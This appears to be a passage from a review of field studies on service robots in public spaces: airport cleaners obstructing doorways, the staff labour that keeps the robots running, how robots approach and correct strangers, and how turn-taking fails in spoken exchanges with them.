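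The robot had broken two norms. People do not come between strangers and their belongings, and they do not stand in a doorway that others are using. The cues were ordinary, such as a bag by someone's feet or a person standing near a toilet with nothing else to do. Brown and colleagues use the term scenic intelligibility for people's ability to see at a glance what is going on in a place, partly from the setting and partly from what others are doing. People can tell from the toilet door why the man is standing still, and from his standing there whose bags they are. The researchers add that a robot lacks experience a human cleaner could draw on, because it has never needed a toilet or had a suitcase to guard.

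A bigger safety margin would keep the robot out of the gap between a man and his suitcase, but it would also rule out many gaps the robot could use without bothering anyone, and make it freeze more often in crowds. It wouldn't keep doorways clear either, since a robot can be a comfortable distance from everyone in sight and still be in front of the door. Cleaning robots are especially prone to this because, as Brown and colleagues note, those with simple navigation patterns try to clean right round the edge of a space, where the doors are.

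### Places that change by the minute

The Ecobot had been sweeping around a closed gate and its counter without disturbing anybody. A few moments later, passengers from an arriving plane began coming through. The robot moved into the gate area and got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, and the cleaning supervisor had to take over and drive it out. The paper is not quite consistent about how badly the robot obstructed people. It blocked their way according to the main text, but they could walk round it according to a caption.

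Most travellers know to let people off before going in. An airport worker would also have several minutes' warning from seeing the plane pull up or colleagues getting ready to open the gate. Collision avoidance responds to people who are already there. By the time the passengers had surrounded the robot, the only safe thing it could do was stop, which left it in their way in front of the gate.

Pelikan and colleagues offer a four-part framework for thinking about such changes. It draws on their own field studies of delivery robots and self-driving shuttle buses and on the work of William H. Whyte, who used film to study how people use small urban spaces. The part on activities sorts what happens in a place by how predictable it is.

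| Kind of activity | Examples from the framework | Who could see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythms | rush hour, students changing classes, the school run | anyone with a timetable |
| Special occasions | building work, a campus festival that closes a road for days | people in touch with the council or the organisers |
| Situations | two people chatting on a bus route, restaurant staff unloading a van | hardly anyone until it happens |

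Daily rhythms are the easiest to handle, and the solution may need no new software. Near one school, the shuttle buses kept blocking the road while parents were dropping off their children, and the parents honked at them. The operators delayed the start of the service until after the morning rush. Airport staff know when planes land, so they could similarly keep a robot away from a gate for twenty minutes after each plane arrives. A timetable would not predict the café queue of three people, so a robot has to recognise the queue when it gets there.

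Pelikan and colleagues add that their framework can be used to argue for keeping robots out of some places at some times. The framework organises examples, and nobody has yet tested whether robots designed with its help do any better. But people who work with robots have independently concluded that robots should be kept out of some places at some times. The European airport's cleaners preferred to send the robots out at night, when the gates were quieter. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes shop owners in Seoul who stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy.

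The people who set a robot's hours may want the public to see it. For *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) spent 20 months at a US airport that was using four floor-cleaning robots fitted with ultraviolet lights. Administrators kept the robots running during the day shift even as passengers returned after the first wave of COVID-19, because they wanted the airport to be known for innovation and wanted passengers to see that it was safe to travel. Many janitors concluded that the robots were out in the daytime "just for show".

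### How good is good enough?

Brown and colleagues seriously consider the argument that the European robots were already good enough. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays they caused lasted only moments. The cleaning staff thought the robots saved them time and helped the airport look modern. Public places also cope with small disruptions all day, and walking round a robot is much like walking round a pushchair or a wet-floor sign.

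One argument against these robots is that small frustrations accumulate. Nobody has added them up, so it is hard to know how much weight this argument deserves. If a robot delays four hundred passengers a day by three seconds each, the total is twenty minutes, probably less than it would take someone to mop the hall by hand. If the only harm were a few seconds' delay spread evenly over hundreds of people, most airports would reasonably accept it.

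These obstructions affect some people more than others. A robot in front of a toilet door is a minor nuisance to someone who can squeeze past it but a serious one to someone in a wheelchair. The number of robots also matters. Brown and colleagues mention reports of traffic jams involving delivery robots in American cities, and they expect more trouble as companies deploy more machines. That seems likely, since a robot that stops for every obstacle will also stop for other stopped robots. Their argument is stronger as a warning about building on the present design than as a complaint about two floor cleaners in one airport.

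Operators could settle much of this by counting unexplained stops, manual takeovers by staff, and the minutes staff spend on each robot, but outsiders rarely see such numbers. Liang and colleagues say that many of the problems in public deployments go undocumented, so newcomers repeat avoidable mistakes. Because of non-disclosure agreements, one person from the autonomous vehicle industry could describe their company's difficulties to Pelikan and colleagues only by pointing to similar examples in the researchers' framework.

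### The people who look after the robots

Another objection to "good enough" is that the robots reached that standard only with a lot of help. At the European airport, staff drove the machines from storage to the place that needed cleaning, started them, watched them and drove them back. They took manual control in two of the three areas where the robots cleaned autonomously, and one session included a call to customer support. Roboticists call this work robot wrangling. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 research papers that mention it and found that the term covers everything from charging a robot to protecting the people near it. Nearly all of the papers describe people assigned to the job, and only two describe people who ended up doing it without being asked.

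In the American study, Kang and Fox held workshops with sixteen janitors and shadowed two at work. The robots stopped abruptly every day, sometimes spilling water. One janitor, Margaret, said that when people walked past on both sides, a robot would start jerking back and forth and might continue after everyone had gone. Janitors had to interrupt their work to deal with a stalled robot or a wet floor, where a passenger could slip. "Ten more minutes, it adds ten more minutes," one of them said of the daily routine. Several asked for an app that would let them send a robot where they needed it, or for one person whose only job was to look after the robots.

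The lead shift manager and an administrator, by contrast, said the robots "augmented" the work of the cleaning staff, and the robot company's technician thought the biggest challenge was getting people used to the equipment. Yet the shift manager with the most training circled five of the fourteen tasks on his maintenance checklist because nobody had taught him how to do them. He and another manager described four places where robots had damaged mats, hit a concession stand or come close to a shop or some bar stools. They blamed software updates that the company had installed remotely without telling them what would change.

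This airport was probably a harder case than most. The company had lent the robots for free in exchange for a place to test early versions of its software. The pandemic had cut the cleaning staff from 79 to about ten, and rehiring was slow, so some of the extra work came from the staff shortage. The janitors also feared for their jobs, which could have affected how they saw the robots. These conditions make the ten minutes a poor estimate for other airports, though they don't explain away the spills.

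Other accounts describe similar work. *AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) mentions an airport staff member whose job was to follow the floor-cleaning robots all day and restart them. *Patchwork*, a study of two waste-labour sites, calls this kind of work "patchwork", meaning human labour that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it does. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) applies the term to airport janitors who "babysit" floor-cleaning robots and mop up after them. These accounts are not independent confirmations, because Fox co-wrote both *Stories from the Frontline* and *AI and Essential Labor*, and one of the researchers who coined "patchwork" wrote the *Patchwork Nation* essay.

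The European cleaners said their robots saved them time, but the American janitors said they lost time to theirs. Both could be right, because a robot that mops a long, quiet hallway may save far more work than it creates, while the same robot in a crowded baggage hall may need someone beside it. Whether a robot saves time also depends on whose time is counted, since it may spare one worker an hour of mopping but stall and take ten minutes from someone on another shift.

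In Seoul, shops had to do some of the extra work of robot delivery. Cheon and Shin did more than 120 hours of fieldwork there and interviewed owners and staff at 15 businesses. A delivery rider comes in and picks up the order, but with a robot, someone from the shop has to leave the counter, carry the food outside and load it. If they take too long, the app keeps beeping and the platform calls them. Some owners reported modest extra sales, but most valued the publicity more.

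The robot company's field operators followed the delivery robots on foot with phones and controllers, wearing ordinary clothes and face masks to blend in with the crowd. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders and came out only if someone had trouble. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". It also disadvantages bystanders, because a visible attendant could tell people whether a stopped robot was waiting for them or stuck. The family at the kerb at least got an explanation when the person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

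## Approaching strangers and starting a conversation

Delivery and cleaning robots mostly need to get past people, but robots that guide, sell or advertise have to get some of them to stop. They do this by choosing people, moving towards them and starting a conversation. These people have usually come to the shop or mall for something else, so a robot can annoy them before it says anything useful.

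### How people open a conversation

*Social robots that naturally initiate interaction with people* (Shi, 2017) lists the steps that earlier researchers found people follow to start a conversation. They pick someone out, walk up, stop at a certain distance, exchange greetings and settle into positions that suit talking, often face to face. By then, both people assume they are in a conversation. The greeting comes partway through, so the other person has had several chances to expect it.

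The early steps of an approach also let strangers refuse politely. Someone who wants directions will often slow down, turn towards a passer-by and look at them a moment longer than is normal between strangers. The passer-by can look away and keep walking without embarrassing either of them, because nobody has asked for anything yet. If a robot speaks without taking these steps first, people have to refuse aloud or ignore a voice that is plainly addressing them.

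Timing is difficult even when the other person expects to talk. Shi tested a humanoid sales robot in a simple mock shop with one visitor and three products. The robot's software used positions and body directions to estimate whether each party was already taking part in a conversation. This robot greeted visitors after an average of 6.3 seconds, compared with 15.4 seconds for a version that first drove to the best place for explaining the product. Participants also preferred the faster version overall.

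Two observers judged that the robot had opened the conversation appropriately in 69 of 75 trials. In the other six, the visitor suddenly turned round and walked past just as the robot came near. The two briefly faced each other, which triggered the greeting, but the speech started slightly late, when the visitor was already leaving. A delay that would hardly matter in the middle of a conversation can spoil a greeting, because the right moment to greet someone is so short.

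### Why the shortest path fails

The obvious way for a sales robot to start a conversation is to find the nearest person, take the shortest path to them and say hello. Satake, Kanda and colleagues tried a simple approach of this kind in an Osaka shopping mall in *How to Approach Humans?* (2010; first presented in 2009). They designed a better one by studying its failures, which they sorted into four kinds.

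- **Unreachable:** the robot never got to the person.
- **Unaware:** the robot spoke, but the person did not notice it.
- **Unsure:** the person noticed the robot and showed interest, but could not tell whether it was trying to talk to them.
- **Rejected:** the person understood and did not want to talk.

The first failure is largely due to speed. Suppose a shopper is walking at 1.2 metres per second, five metres from a robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs ten seconds to reach the shopper's original position, and by then the shopper has walked twelve metres. If the robot does catch up, it arrives from behind, where people are least likely to see it. Shoppers who hear a voice behind them may reasonably assume that it is addressing someone else.

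Being unsure whether the robot is addressing them is probably the most awkward of the four for the person. If they stop and wait for a robot that turns out to be addressing nobody, the robot has caused them to make a small social mistake in public.

Satake and colleagues' improved model has three phases. In the first, the robot predicts where people nearby will walk and chooses one it has a good chance of meeting. In the second, while still at Hall's public distance, it moves to approach from the front, where the person can see it coming. In the third, at social distance, it shows without words that it is approaching this particular person to talk, and then starts the conversation.

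To choose a target, the software gives every possible meeting a score:

score = P(ack) × P(front) × P(gaze) × discount for uncertainty

Roughly, P(ack) is the chance that the person will acknowledge the robot, P(front) is the chance that the robot can get in front of them, and P(gaze) is the chance that they will be looking toward it. The discount is a number below one that shrinks the further ahead the robot has to predict, because a forecast of where a shopper will be in ten seconds is less reliable than a forecast for two seconds.

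Because the score is a product, one very low factor is enough to rule a person out. In an invented example, a woman who is close to the robot but has her back to it, looking into a shop window, might get values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95, for a score of about 0.01. A man who is further away but walking towards the robot might get 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, for a score of about 0.27. The simple program would send the robot to the woman, while the model sends it to the man.

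In the field trial, the robot started a conversation in 33 of 59 attempts (56%) when it used the model, and in 20 of 57 (35%) when it used the simple approach. The table shows where the other attempts failed. Each percentage in the table is a share of the people still left at that stage.

| | Simple approach | Three-phase model |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 14 of 57 (25%) | 2 of 59 (3%) |
| Unaware | 6 of 43 (14%) | 2 of 57 (4%) |
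| Unsure | 9 of 37 (24%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| Rejected | 8 of 28 (29%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Conversation started | 20 of 57 (35%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |

The overall success rate is the product of the rates for the four stages. It is about 0.56 for the model (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.82 × 0.73) and about 0.35 for the simple approach (0.75 × 0.86 × 0.76 × 0.71). If the simple approach had the model's rates for the first two stages, reaching people and being seen by them, its overall rate would be about 0.50 (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.76 × 0.71). So those two stages account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two approaches.

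The model reduced the other two failures much less. Almost one person in five who noticed the robot was still unsure why it had approached. People who understood turned it down about as often as before, which makes sense because a better path doesn't make people want to talk. Slightly more people refused the improved robot (12 rather than 8) because more of them understood the invitation. The trial was small, with 116 approaches in one mall, so the differences at the later stages could easily be due to chance.

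A robot also needs to stop trying when people don't respond. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* (Agrigoroaie, Ciocirlan and Tapus, 2020) describes a robot sent uninvited to the office doors of university staff to ask them to fill in a questionnaire about stress at work. If nobody responded within 30 seconds, it drove up to the desk, said "Excuse me, can you please listen to me?" and repeated its message. After another 15 seconds of silence, it delivered the message a third time.

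Of the 42 people the robot visited, 29 took part and 13 ignored or avoided it. Between people, ignoring a stranger's request twice is a fairly clear refusal, and asking a third time would seem rude. Only the 29 who took part filled in questionnaires afterwards, so the study provides little evidence of how the persistence felt to those who least wanted it. Someone sitting at their own desk also can't walk away as easily as a shopper can.

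### Handing out flyers

People who hand out flyers have to approach strangers all day and need only a second or two of their time. Shi studied recordings of ten people doing this in an Osaka shopping mall and analysed each person's first 40 offers. Their acceptance rates ranged from 12.5% to 77.5%. Shi sorted the offers by whether the giver walked up to the pedestrian or waited, and by when the giver held out the flyer.

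| What the giver did | Offers accepted |
|---|---|
| Waited, with arm already out | 21 of 99 (21%) |
| Waited, and held out the flyer when the pedestrian was near | 58 of 176 (33%) |
| Approached, with arm already out | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Approached, and held out the flyer when near | 76 of 105 (72%) |

In the best technique, givers looked at the pedestrian throughout and approached slightly to one side, ending about 1.3 metres in front of the pedestrian and 0.7 metres to the side. They stopped walking and finished extending the arm at almost the same moment. If a pedestrian was heading straight for them, they first moved out of the way. This left the pedestrian's path open, so refusing took no effort.

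Pedestrians were also more likely to take a flyer if they had just seen someone else accept one. Of those who had, 56% took one, compared with 36% of those who had seen no earlier offer and 32% of those who had seen a refusal.

Ten givers are too few to separate the effect of technique from other differences between them, such as charm or what was on the flyer. Shi therefore programmed the best technique into a robot and tested it. The software compared plans up to 15 seconds ahead, giving less weight to later predictions. It weighed the chance of handing over a flyer against the discomfort to others nearby, which it estimated from how close the robot would come to them. If going to one pedestrian meant cutting across another's path, the robot might approach the second pedestrian instead.

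The robot handed out flyers in a mall hallway for 200 minutes with this method and for 200 minutes with a simpler one, in which it stayed in place and held out a flyer to people who came near. It gave away 0.18 flyers per passer-by with this method and 0.12 with the simpler one, compared with 0.10 for three human givers of average ability.

The robot with the full method did not offer flyers to significantly more of the passers-by (21%, against 17%), although Shi counts the prediction that it would as confirmed. Acceptance improved more clearly. Excluding people who had just seen someone else accept, 77% took the flyer from the approaching robot and 51% from the waiting one. The gain came mainly from making the offer well, whereas in Satake and colleagues' trial it came mainly from reaching people.

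The comparison with humans is less convincing because the human figures came from earlier recordings and passers-by had rarely encountered a robot. Of 16 people who explained why they had accepted, six gave reasons about the robot itself, such as wanting to see how it would react. Six others said the offer had seemed natural. One recalled that the robot had come up slowly and held out its arm, "So I just reached out and took it." This is good technique, but it also suggests that people may accept a well-timed flyer before deciding whether they want it.

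### Robots that wait to be noticed

Calling out to strangers is unpleasant work for people too. Shi describes a young clerk in a mall who repeated the same lines about pudding all day, even when few people were passing, and who quit within weeks because of the stress. Shi then interviewed ten store managers there about using robots. Eight wanted one and the other two wanted to try it. Four said a robot must not bother visitors. In the shop trials that followed, Shi's team kept the robots in one place because it was hard to keep a moving robot out of people's way.

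In each trial, the team compared eight hours with the robot to eight hours without it, at the same times and on the same days of the week. At the cake shop and the drugstore, the robot turned towards passers-by and advertised the products. At the donut shop, it handed out coupons.

| | Stopped nearby, without robot | Stopped nearby, with robot | Visited the shop, without robot | Visited the shop, with robot |
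|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake shop | 2.7% | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Drugstore | 1.4% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Donut shop | 3.3% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The robots were much better at making people stop than at getting them to visit the shop, and the small rise in visits at the drugstore was not statistically significant. Many of the people who stopped were children. The manager of the cake shop liked the robot at weekends but was less keen to use it on weekdays, when she found it embarrassing to run the shop surrounded by children.

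A stationary robot can also get strangers to speak first. In *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall*, Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2022) put a robot about 30 cm tall on a table and tried three ways of attracting attention, each for two days. The robot waved and asked people to talk to it, danced, or held its head and muttered "I'm in trouble. What should I do?" Across more than 5,000 pedestrians, the muttering made more people stop and kept them there longer. It also outperformed all four human advertisers given the same job, while greeting and dancing did about as well as the humans.

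The muttering robot lets people choose whether to get involved, whereas the usual opening imposes on a stranger. Those who don't get involved can walk on without refusing anything. The street robot in *Peek into the `White-Box'* attracted help in a similar way, with passers-by stepping in 29 times in 15.5 hours.

Okafuji and colleagues' robot asked people for help it did not need so that it could tell them about a shop. A human advertiser who faked a headache to get people to stop would be breaking a fairly serious norm about honesty. People may forgive a small robot for doing this once, because it is visibly a toy-like machine and they get a voucher for a bottle of water. If many shops did it, people would learn to ignore robots that asked for help, including any that really were stuck in front of a lift.

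Language models have made these robots better at talking but have not solved the problem of when to start a conversation. Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives You to Interact?*, put a robot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o next to the map in an Osaka mall for two days. Whenever its camera detected somebody, the robot turned its head and said a fixed welcome rather than one generated by GPT-4o. Of the 232 groups that stopped to look, 163 (70%) began a conversation, though overlapping speech and bad timing often caused trouble during these conversations.

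That 70% is not comparable with Satake and colleagues' 56%, because Koike and colleagues counted only groups that had already stopped. The figure leaves out anyone who heard the welcome and kept walking, including people who found it annoying.

The best recent evidence on what happens after people stop comes from *From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026), a 12-day study in a Japanese bedding shop. The study alternated between no robot, a small talking robot at the entrance, and the same robot on a white display stand with a sample pillow.

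| | No robot | Robot | Robot on stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 | 328 | 497 |
| A clerk approached them | 29 | 44 | 24 |
| Entered the shop | 47 | 66 | 47 |
| Got help from a clerk inside | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Bought something | 17 | 18 | 13 |

Song and colleagues stress that, among people who stopped, the share who entered fell from 32% without the robot to 20% with it and 9% with it on its stand. The number who entered did not fall. The share dropped because the robot led more people to stop, and most of these additional people had no plans to buy a mattress. Children on their own made up 3% of those who stopped when there was no robot and 40% when it was on the stand. "We don't actually want child traffic," the manager said. There were too few purchases to show whether the robot affected sales.

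The drop in help from clerks came partly from politeness. In interviews, the clerks said they did not like to interrupt customers who were talking with the robot. They watched for a pause, but the robot sometimes responded slowly or misrecognized speech, so they had trouble telling when a conversation had finished. They were applying the ordinary norm against interrupting conversations to a robot that was meant to bring them customers.

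Song and colleagues suggest having the robot announce that a clerk will help, though they note an earlier study found that customers may dislike this. A light or a glance towards the clerk might convey the same message more discreetly.

### Robots that correct people

People can easily ignore an advertisement, but a correction implies that they have done something wrong and that the speaker is entitled to say so. Strangers seldom correct one another in public and mostly leave it to guards and shop staff, whose jobs give them a right that a robot does not have of its own. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier Japanese studies in which more pedestrians put away their smartphones when a robot approached them like a security guard than when it was friendly. A noticeable share of people in such studies still ignored the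 robots, partly because they did not take the technology seriously.

Edirisinghe and colleagues tried to give a robot the authority of a guard. They interviewed three professional guards, dressed the robot in a guard's uniform and had it manage the queue at a children's event for ten days. It led newcomers to the end of the queue, made announcements, answered questions and told people off for things like not lining up properly or not moving forward.

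*Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024), a Kyoto University thesis that covers this trial and two others, reports that the robot dealt with 2,486 visitors and made 54 corrections, 52 of which people obeyed.

The robot achieved its 96% rate in a very easy case. Most people had broken the rule by accident, and closing a gap in a queue takes almost no effort. Several parents may also have been trying to set a good example. Edirisinghe expects much less success with people who misbehave on purpose or badly want to do what the robot forbids. A human operator also confirmed every correction before the robot spoke, because wrongly accusing someone could start a conflict.

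It is also unclear how people felt about being corrected, because the researchers interviewed only six visitors whom the robot had corrected, along with 81 whom it had not. Most comments were favourable, although some people felt intimidated or embarrassed. People who resented the robot were probably more likely to refuse an interview, so reactions overall may have been worse.

In the thesis's shop trial, a robot guided customers to products and admonished people who broke the rules for 13 days. Edirisinghe had drawn three design principles from interviews with the staff: the robot should seem friendly, make its requests politely and never correct anyone by mistake. Many customers and staff liked the robot, but here too the researchers did not find out what the people it had admonished thought.

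Edirisinghe tried a less direct method in a hat shop. When someone might mishandle the stock, the shop's staff usually greet them rather than confront them, so that the person knows somebody is watching. For 11 days, the robot did something similar, giving compliments that also showed customers it could see what they were doing. When a customer picked up a hat, it praised the choice and suggested trying it on, and when a customer wore one, it said the hat looked good.

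The hat shop robot approached customers using almost the same method that had failed in Osaka. Its software found the closest person ten times a second and sent the robot towards them by the shortest path, stopping two metres away. The robot failed to reach 98 of the 196 customers it approached, and it spoke to 96. The Osaka robot's simple approach had missed only a quarter of its targets. The path may not be the only reason for the difference, because the hat shop's aisles were less than 90 cm wide and the robot changed course whenever somebody else came closer.

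About half of the customers ignored the robot's suggestion to try on a hat. The rest smiled, nodded or thanked it. Around 30% of the time, the robot misread what people were doing and made an unsuitable remark. Most customers did not react to these mistakes, and the others tended to enjoy them. One woman laughed and told the robot, "I'm not wearing a hat!" The remote operator stepped in 34 times, mostly to stop the robot from disturbing the shop's staff.

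Of the 42 groups of customers interviewed, 28 liked the robot, 13 were neutral and one disliked it. When asked specifically about the robot watching and encouraging customers, five of 40 groups were negative. Two of the five disliked uninvited talk from any shop assistant, human or robot, and two felt that the robot was monitoring them. Better timing or a better path would not help such customers much, because they object to the approach itself.

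The robot was supposed to make people feel watched. Of 41 groups, 37 thought it could prevent bad behaviour, and 22 of those mentioned feeling watched. But the researchers never saw anyone try to damage or steal a hat, so the trial gives no direct evidence that the robot deterred anybody. Edirisinghe warns that shops could rely on such robots to pick out suspicious customers, and that biased training data could make the robots target some groups of people more than others. If a robot followed only certain customers around the shop, they would find it hard to take its compliments as friendly.

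## Breakdowns in conversation

Someone who stops for a robot and answers its greeting expects the ordinary rules of conversation to apply. A robot can approach well and still break those rules a few seconds later by talking over the person's answer, leaving a question unanswered, or asking for information the person has just given.

### How people take turns and fix misunderstandings

Turn-taking is how speakers coordinate who talks when, and people do it very quickly. Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in filmed conversations in ten languages and found a mean gap of 208 milliseconds. Language averages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

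Other studies give different figures, partly because they measure differently. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists averages for English between 236 and 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with a mean of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a longer average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer among speakers of Garrwa, an Australian language, but this is still faster than the robots in this section usually respond.

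*The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that planning even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so a listener who answers after 200 must have started preparing while the other person was still talking. Listeners predict the end of a turn from its grammar, its intonation, and where the speaker is looking.

People in a conversation know what kind of turn should come next. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for a yes or a no. Conversation analysts call these adjacency pairs. After the first half of a pair, anything that follows counts as a response, including silence. If a shopper asks where the toilets are and the assistant says nothing for two seconds, the shopper will assume that the assistant did not hear, does not know or does not want to say.

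Repair is what speakers do to fix a problem of hearing, speaking or understanding. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, 2015) studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages and found that a listener signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners did this in three main ways: they asked for everything again ("Huh?"), asked about one part ("Who?"), or offered a guess to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to be as specific as they could, which saves the other person work, but noise made "Huh?" much more likely.

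A robot that mishears someone can therefore still behave considerately by asking "The computing section?" The breakdown is worse when the robot gives no sign that anything has gone wrong, or when it keeps asking the person to repeat everything, as the robot bartender did.

### What happens between a question and a robot's reply

Most talking robots handle speech with a series of programs, each of which can add a delay or an error. One separates the voice from background noise, another detects when the person has finished speaking, and others turn the sound into words, compose a reply and speak it.

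A microphone in a shopping mall picks up announcements, other customers and the robot's own voice. *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) describes a guide robot tested in a Japanese mall. The robot switched off its microphone whenever it spoke to avoid picking up its own voice, so nobody could interrupt it. A visitor who said "no, the other one" halfway through the directions would have had to listen to the rest, and a human guide who kept talking like that would seem rude.

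Robots can also fail to hear quiet speakers. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran et al., 2026) describes an audio system built for robots at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In the laboratory, the system got 7.18% of characters wrong with loud background noise and 6.71% without it, so noise made little difference. At the Expo, it usually worked but sometimes missed people who spoke too quietly. The laboratory figures came from one person speaking from about a metre away, who presumably knew they needed to be heard. A shy visitor may not speak up, and will feel ignored when the robot does not react.

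Robots usually detect the end of a person's turn by waiting for a fixed period of silence, such as half a second or a second. The right length is hard to choose because people also pause in the middle of turns. A robot that waits half a second will interrupt people who are searching for a word, but waiting a full second will make it slow to respond even to a simple "yes".

Inoue and colleagues used a model called voice activity projection, which works from the sound of the voice without recognising the words. Ten times a second, it predicts who will be talking during the next two seconds, which it divides into four slots. In each slot, each of the two speakers is either talking or silent, which makes 2^(4 × 2) = 256 possible patterns. The software adds up the probabilities for the next 0.6 seconds to estimate whether the person is about to stop talking. In the mall, the model timed 51% of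 the robot's replies. For the rest, the robot had to wait for an online speech recogniser to decide that the sentence was complete.

Speech recognition errors can make a robot seem not to care what people say. A robot in a university library asked a visitor whether its directions were clear, and the visitor said "yes thanks". The robot recognised this as "no thanks" and repeated all the directions.

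Composing the reply takes time as well, especially if the robot has to send the text to a language model over the internet. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025), the mean delay was 1.35 seconds, including 0.76 seconds for the language model. Some replies took up to 4.88 seconds. The delays often led to overlapping speech and hesitation. After two seconds, a person is likely to think the robot hasn't heard and start again, just as the robot begins to answer the first attempt.

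Finally, the robot has to address the right person. The android in a German museum, which ran on ChatGPT, could not tell one visitor from another. It kept a record of the conversation until somebody reset it by hand, which did not always happen between visitors. The language model could therefore receive a newcomer's first question as a continuation of the previous visitor's conversation.

*Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (Serholt, Pareto and colleagues, 2020) divides the resulting violations into active and passive. In an active violation, the robot does something it should not, such as interrupting, making an irrelevant comment or turning its back. In a passive one, it fails to do something expected, usually by not answering. In the study's recordings, 41% of violations were active and 59% passive, but the setting was a maths game in Swedish classrooms, so the proportions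 are no guide to shops or stations. The same fault can produce either kind. If a robot misses half a sentence, it may stay silent or answer the half it caught. Making a robot quicker to speak in order to eliminate silences may well lead to more interruptions.

### A robot at a library entrance

In *Unraveling the thread*, Tisserand, Stephenson and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of such trouble in public. They put Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest, near the reception desk of a university library, where it could give directions and information. They filmed 730 encounters, about nine hours in total, with French-speaking visitors who had not been recruited. Pepper used silence to detect the end of a turn and keywords to select a prepared reply.

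Many visitors greeted Pepper without stopping, as people do with colleagues in a corridor. One said "hello Pepper, have a nice day" and walked on. Pepper recognised the "hello", introduced itself and offered to help, although the visitor was already leaving. Another visitor called out a friendly greeting in passing, and Pepper asked if he was looking for something. He said he was just saying hello, then remarked that Pepper hadn't answered him. Pepper had spoken about half a second after his greeting, but it had asked a sales assistant's question instead of greeting him back, so for him the greeting was still unanswered.

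A longer exchange shows how delay changes what words mean. Pepper said hi to two visitors and asked if it could help, which called for a greeting and an answer. One visitor said hi, and both visitors laughed. She then asked Pepper how it was and added that yes, it could help her. It was now Pepper's turn, and she could expect it to answer her question and begin to help her.

When a visitor said "yes" and asked another question in the same breath, Pepper was silent for a second and a half. Its software was ready for a "yes" at this point but failed to process one combined with a question. The visitor said, "If you don't answer me," and two more seconds passed before Pepper asked, "How can I help you?"

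If Pepper had asked this a fifth of a second after the visitor's "yes", it would have been a normal next step, though a little brusque because she had just asked how Pepper was. But Pepper asked it after she had already treated the silence as a failure to answer, so it served as a late reply to her complaint and left "how are you" unanswered. Tisserand and colleagues consider the problem repaired at this point, but the visitor did most of the repairing. She pointed out the silence and then waited for Pepper to speak, when she could have walked away.

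People also adapted by talking more as if they were using a search engine. One visitor said "yes" to Pepper's offer of directions or information and immediately asked for a coffee. Pepper responded to the "yes" and talked over the request for coffee, asking how it could help. The visitor then asked where the coffee was, a question better suited to a machine that gives directions. Another visitor, looking for the computing section, said "uh" and paused briefly. Pepper cut in to ask where they had said they wanted to go, and this time the visitor gave only the name of the section.

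These interruptions had a systematic cause. In 190 encounters that the researchers coded in detail, people responded 81 times by accepting something Pepper had said or offered. In 44 of those cases they added something else in the same turn, usually a question or request, and in 27 of the 44 they paused first, for 0.7 seconds on average. A robot that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn would talk over many of these additions. Waiting long enough to avoid this would leave an awkward silence after each of the other 37 acceptances, where the person had finished.

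A pause could also mean something different when two visitors were talking to Pepper. When Pepper asked one pair if they were looking for something, one of them began with "uh" just as the other started to ask about the floor with the sports books. The second visitor broke off after "the floor", waited 0.4 seconds and began again. Pepper took the fragment as a complete question and explained how to get upstairs. A human receptionist would have seen immediately that the visitor had paused because both friends had started talking at the same time.

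Even Pepper's standard offer of help caused trouble. Visitors often hesitated before accepting it, and when a friend asked one of them what they wanted to ask Pepper, the visitor said "dunno". They had accepted because people are expected to answer an offer, not because they needed anything. Tisserand and colleagues suggest that designers might drop the offer. Better speech recognition would not have helped, because Pepper was asking people who needed nothing to think of a request.

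The study describes typical failures but does not report what share of the 730 encounters went wrong. Visitors also often tried to make Pepper fail and considered it a success when it did. The transcripts are strongest as evidence of how particular failures happen.

### Trials that avoided the problem

Some earlier trials avoided the limits of speech recognition by having a person listen instead. Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues, in *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context*, ran a robot that gave out coupons and directions in a Japanese shopping mall. A remote operator decided when the robot should start talking, listened to visitors and pressed a button to indicate what they had said. Software then chose one of 141 prepared behaviours.

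In a trial where a person did the listening for the robot, visitors treated it much as they would a shop assistant. Almost all of them waited for it to say "Here you are" before taking a coupon that had obviously finished printing. Most of those who interacted with the robot thanked it, while nobody thanked the display when it stood alone. The trial is good evidence that people use conversational manners with a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot could have held the conversation without that person's help.

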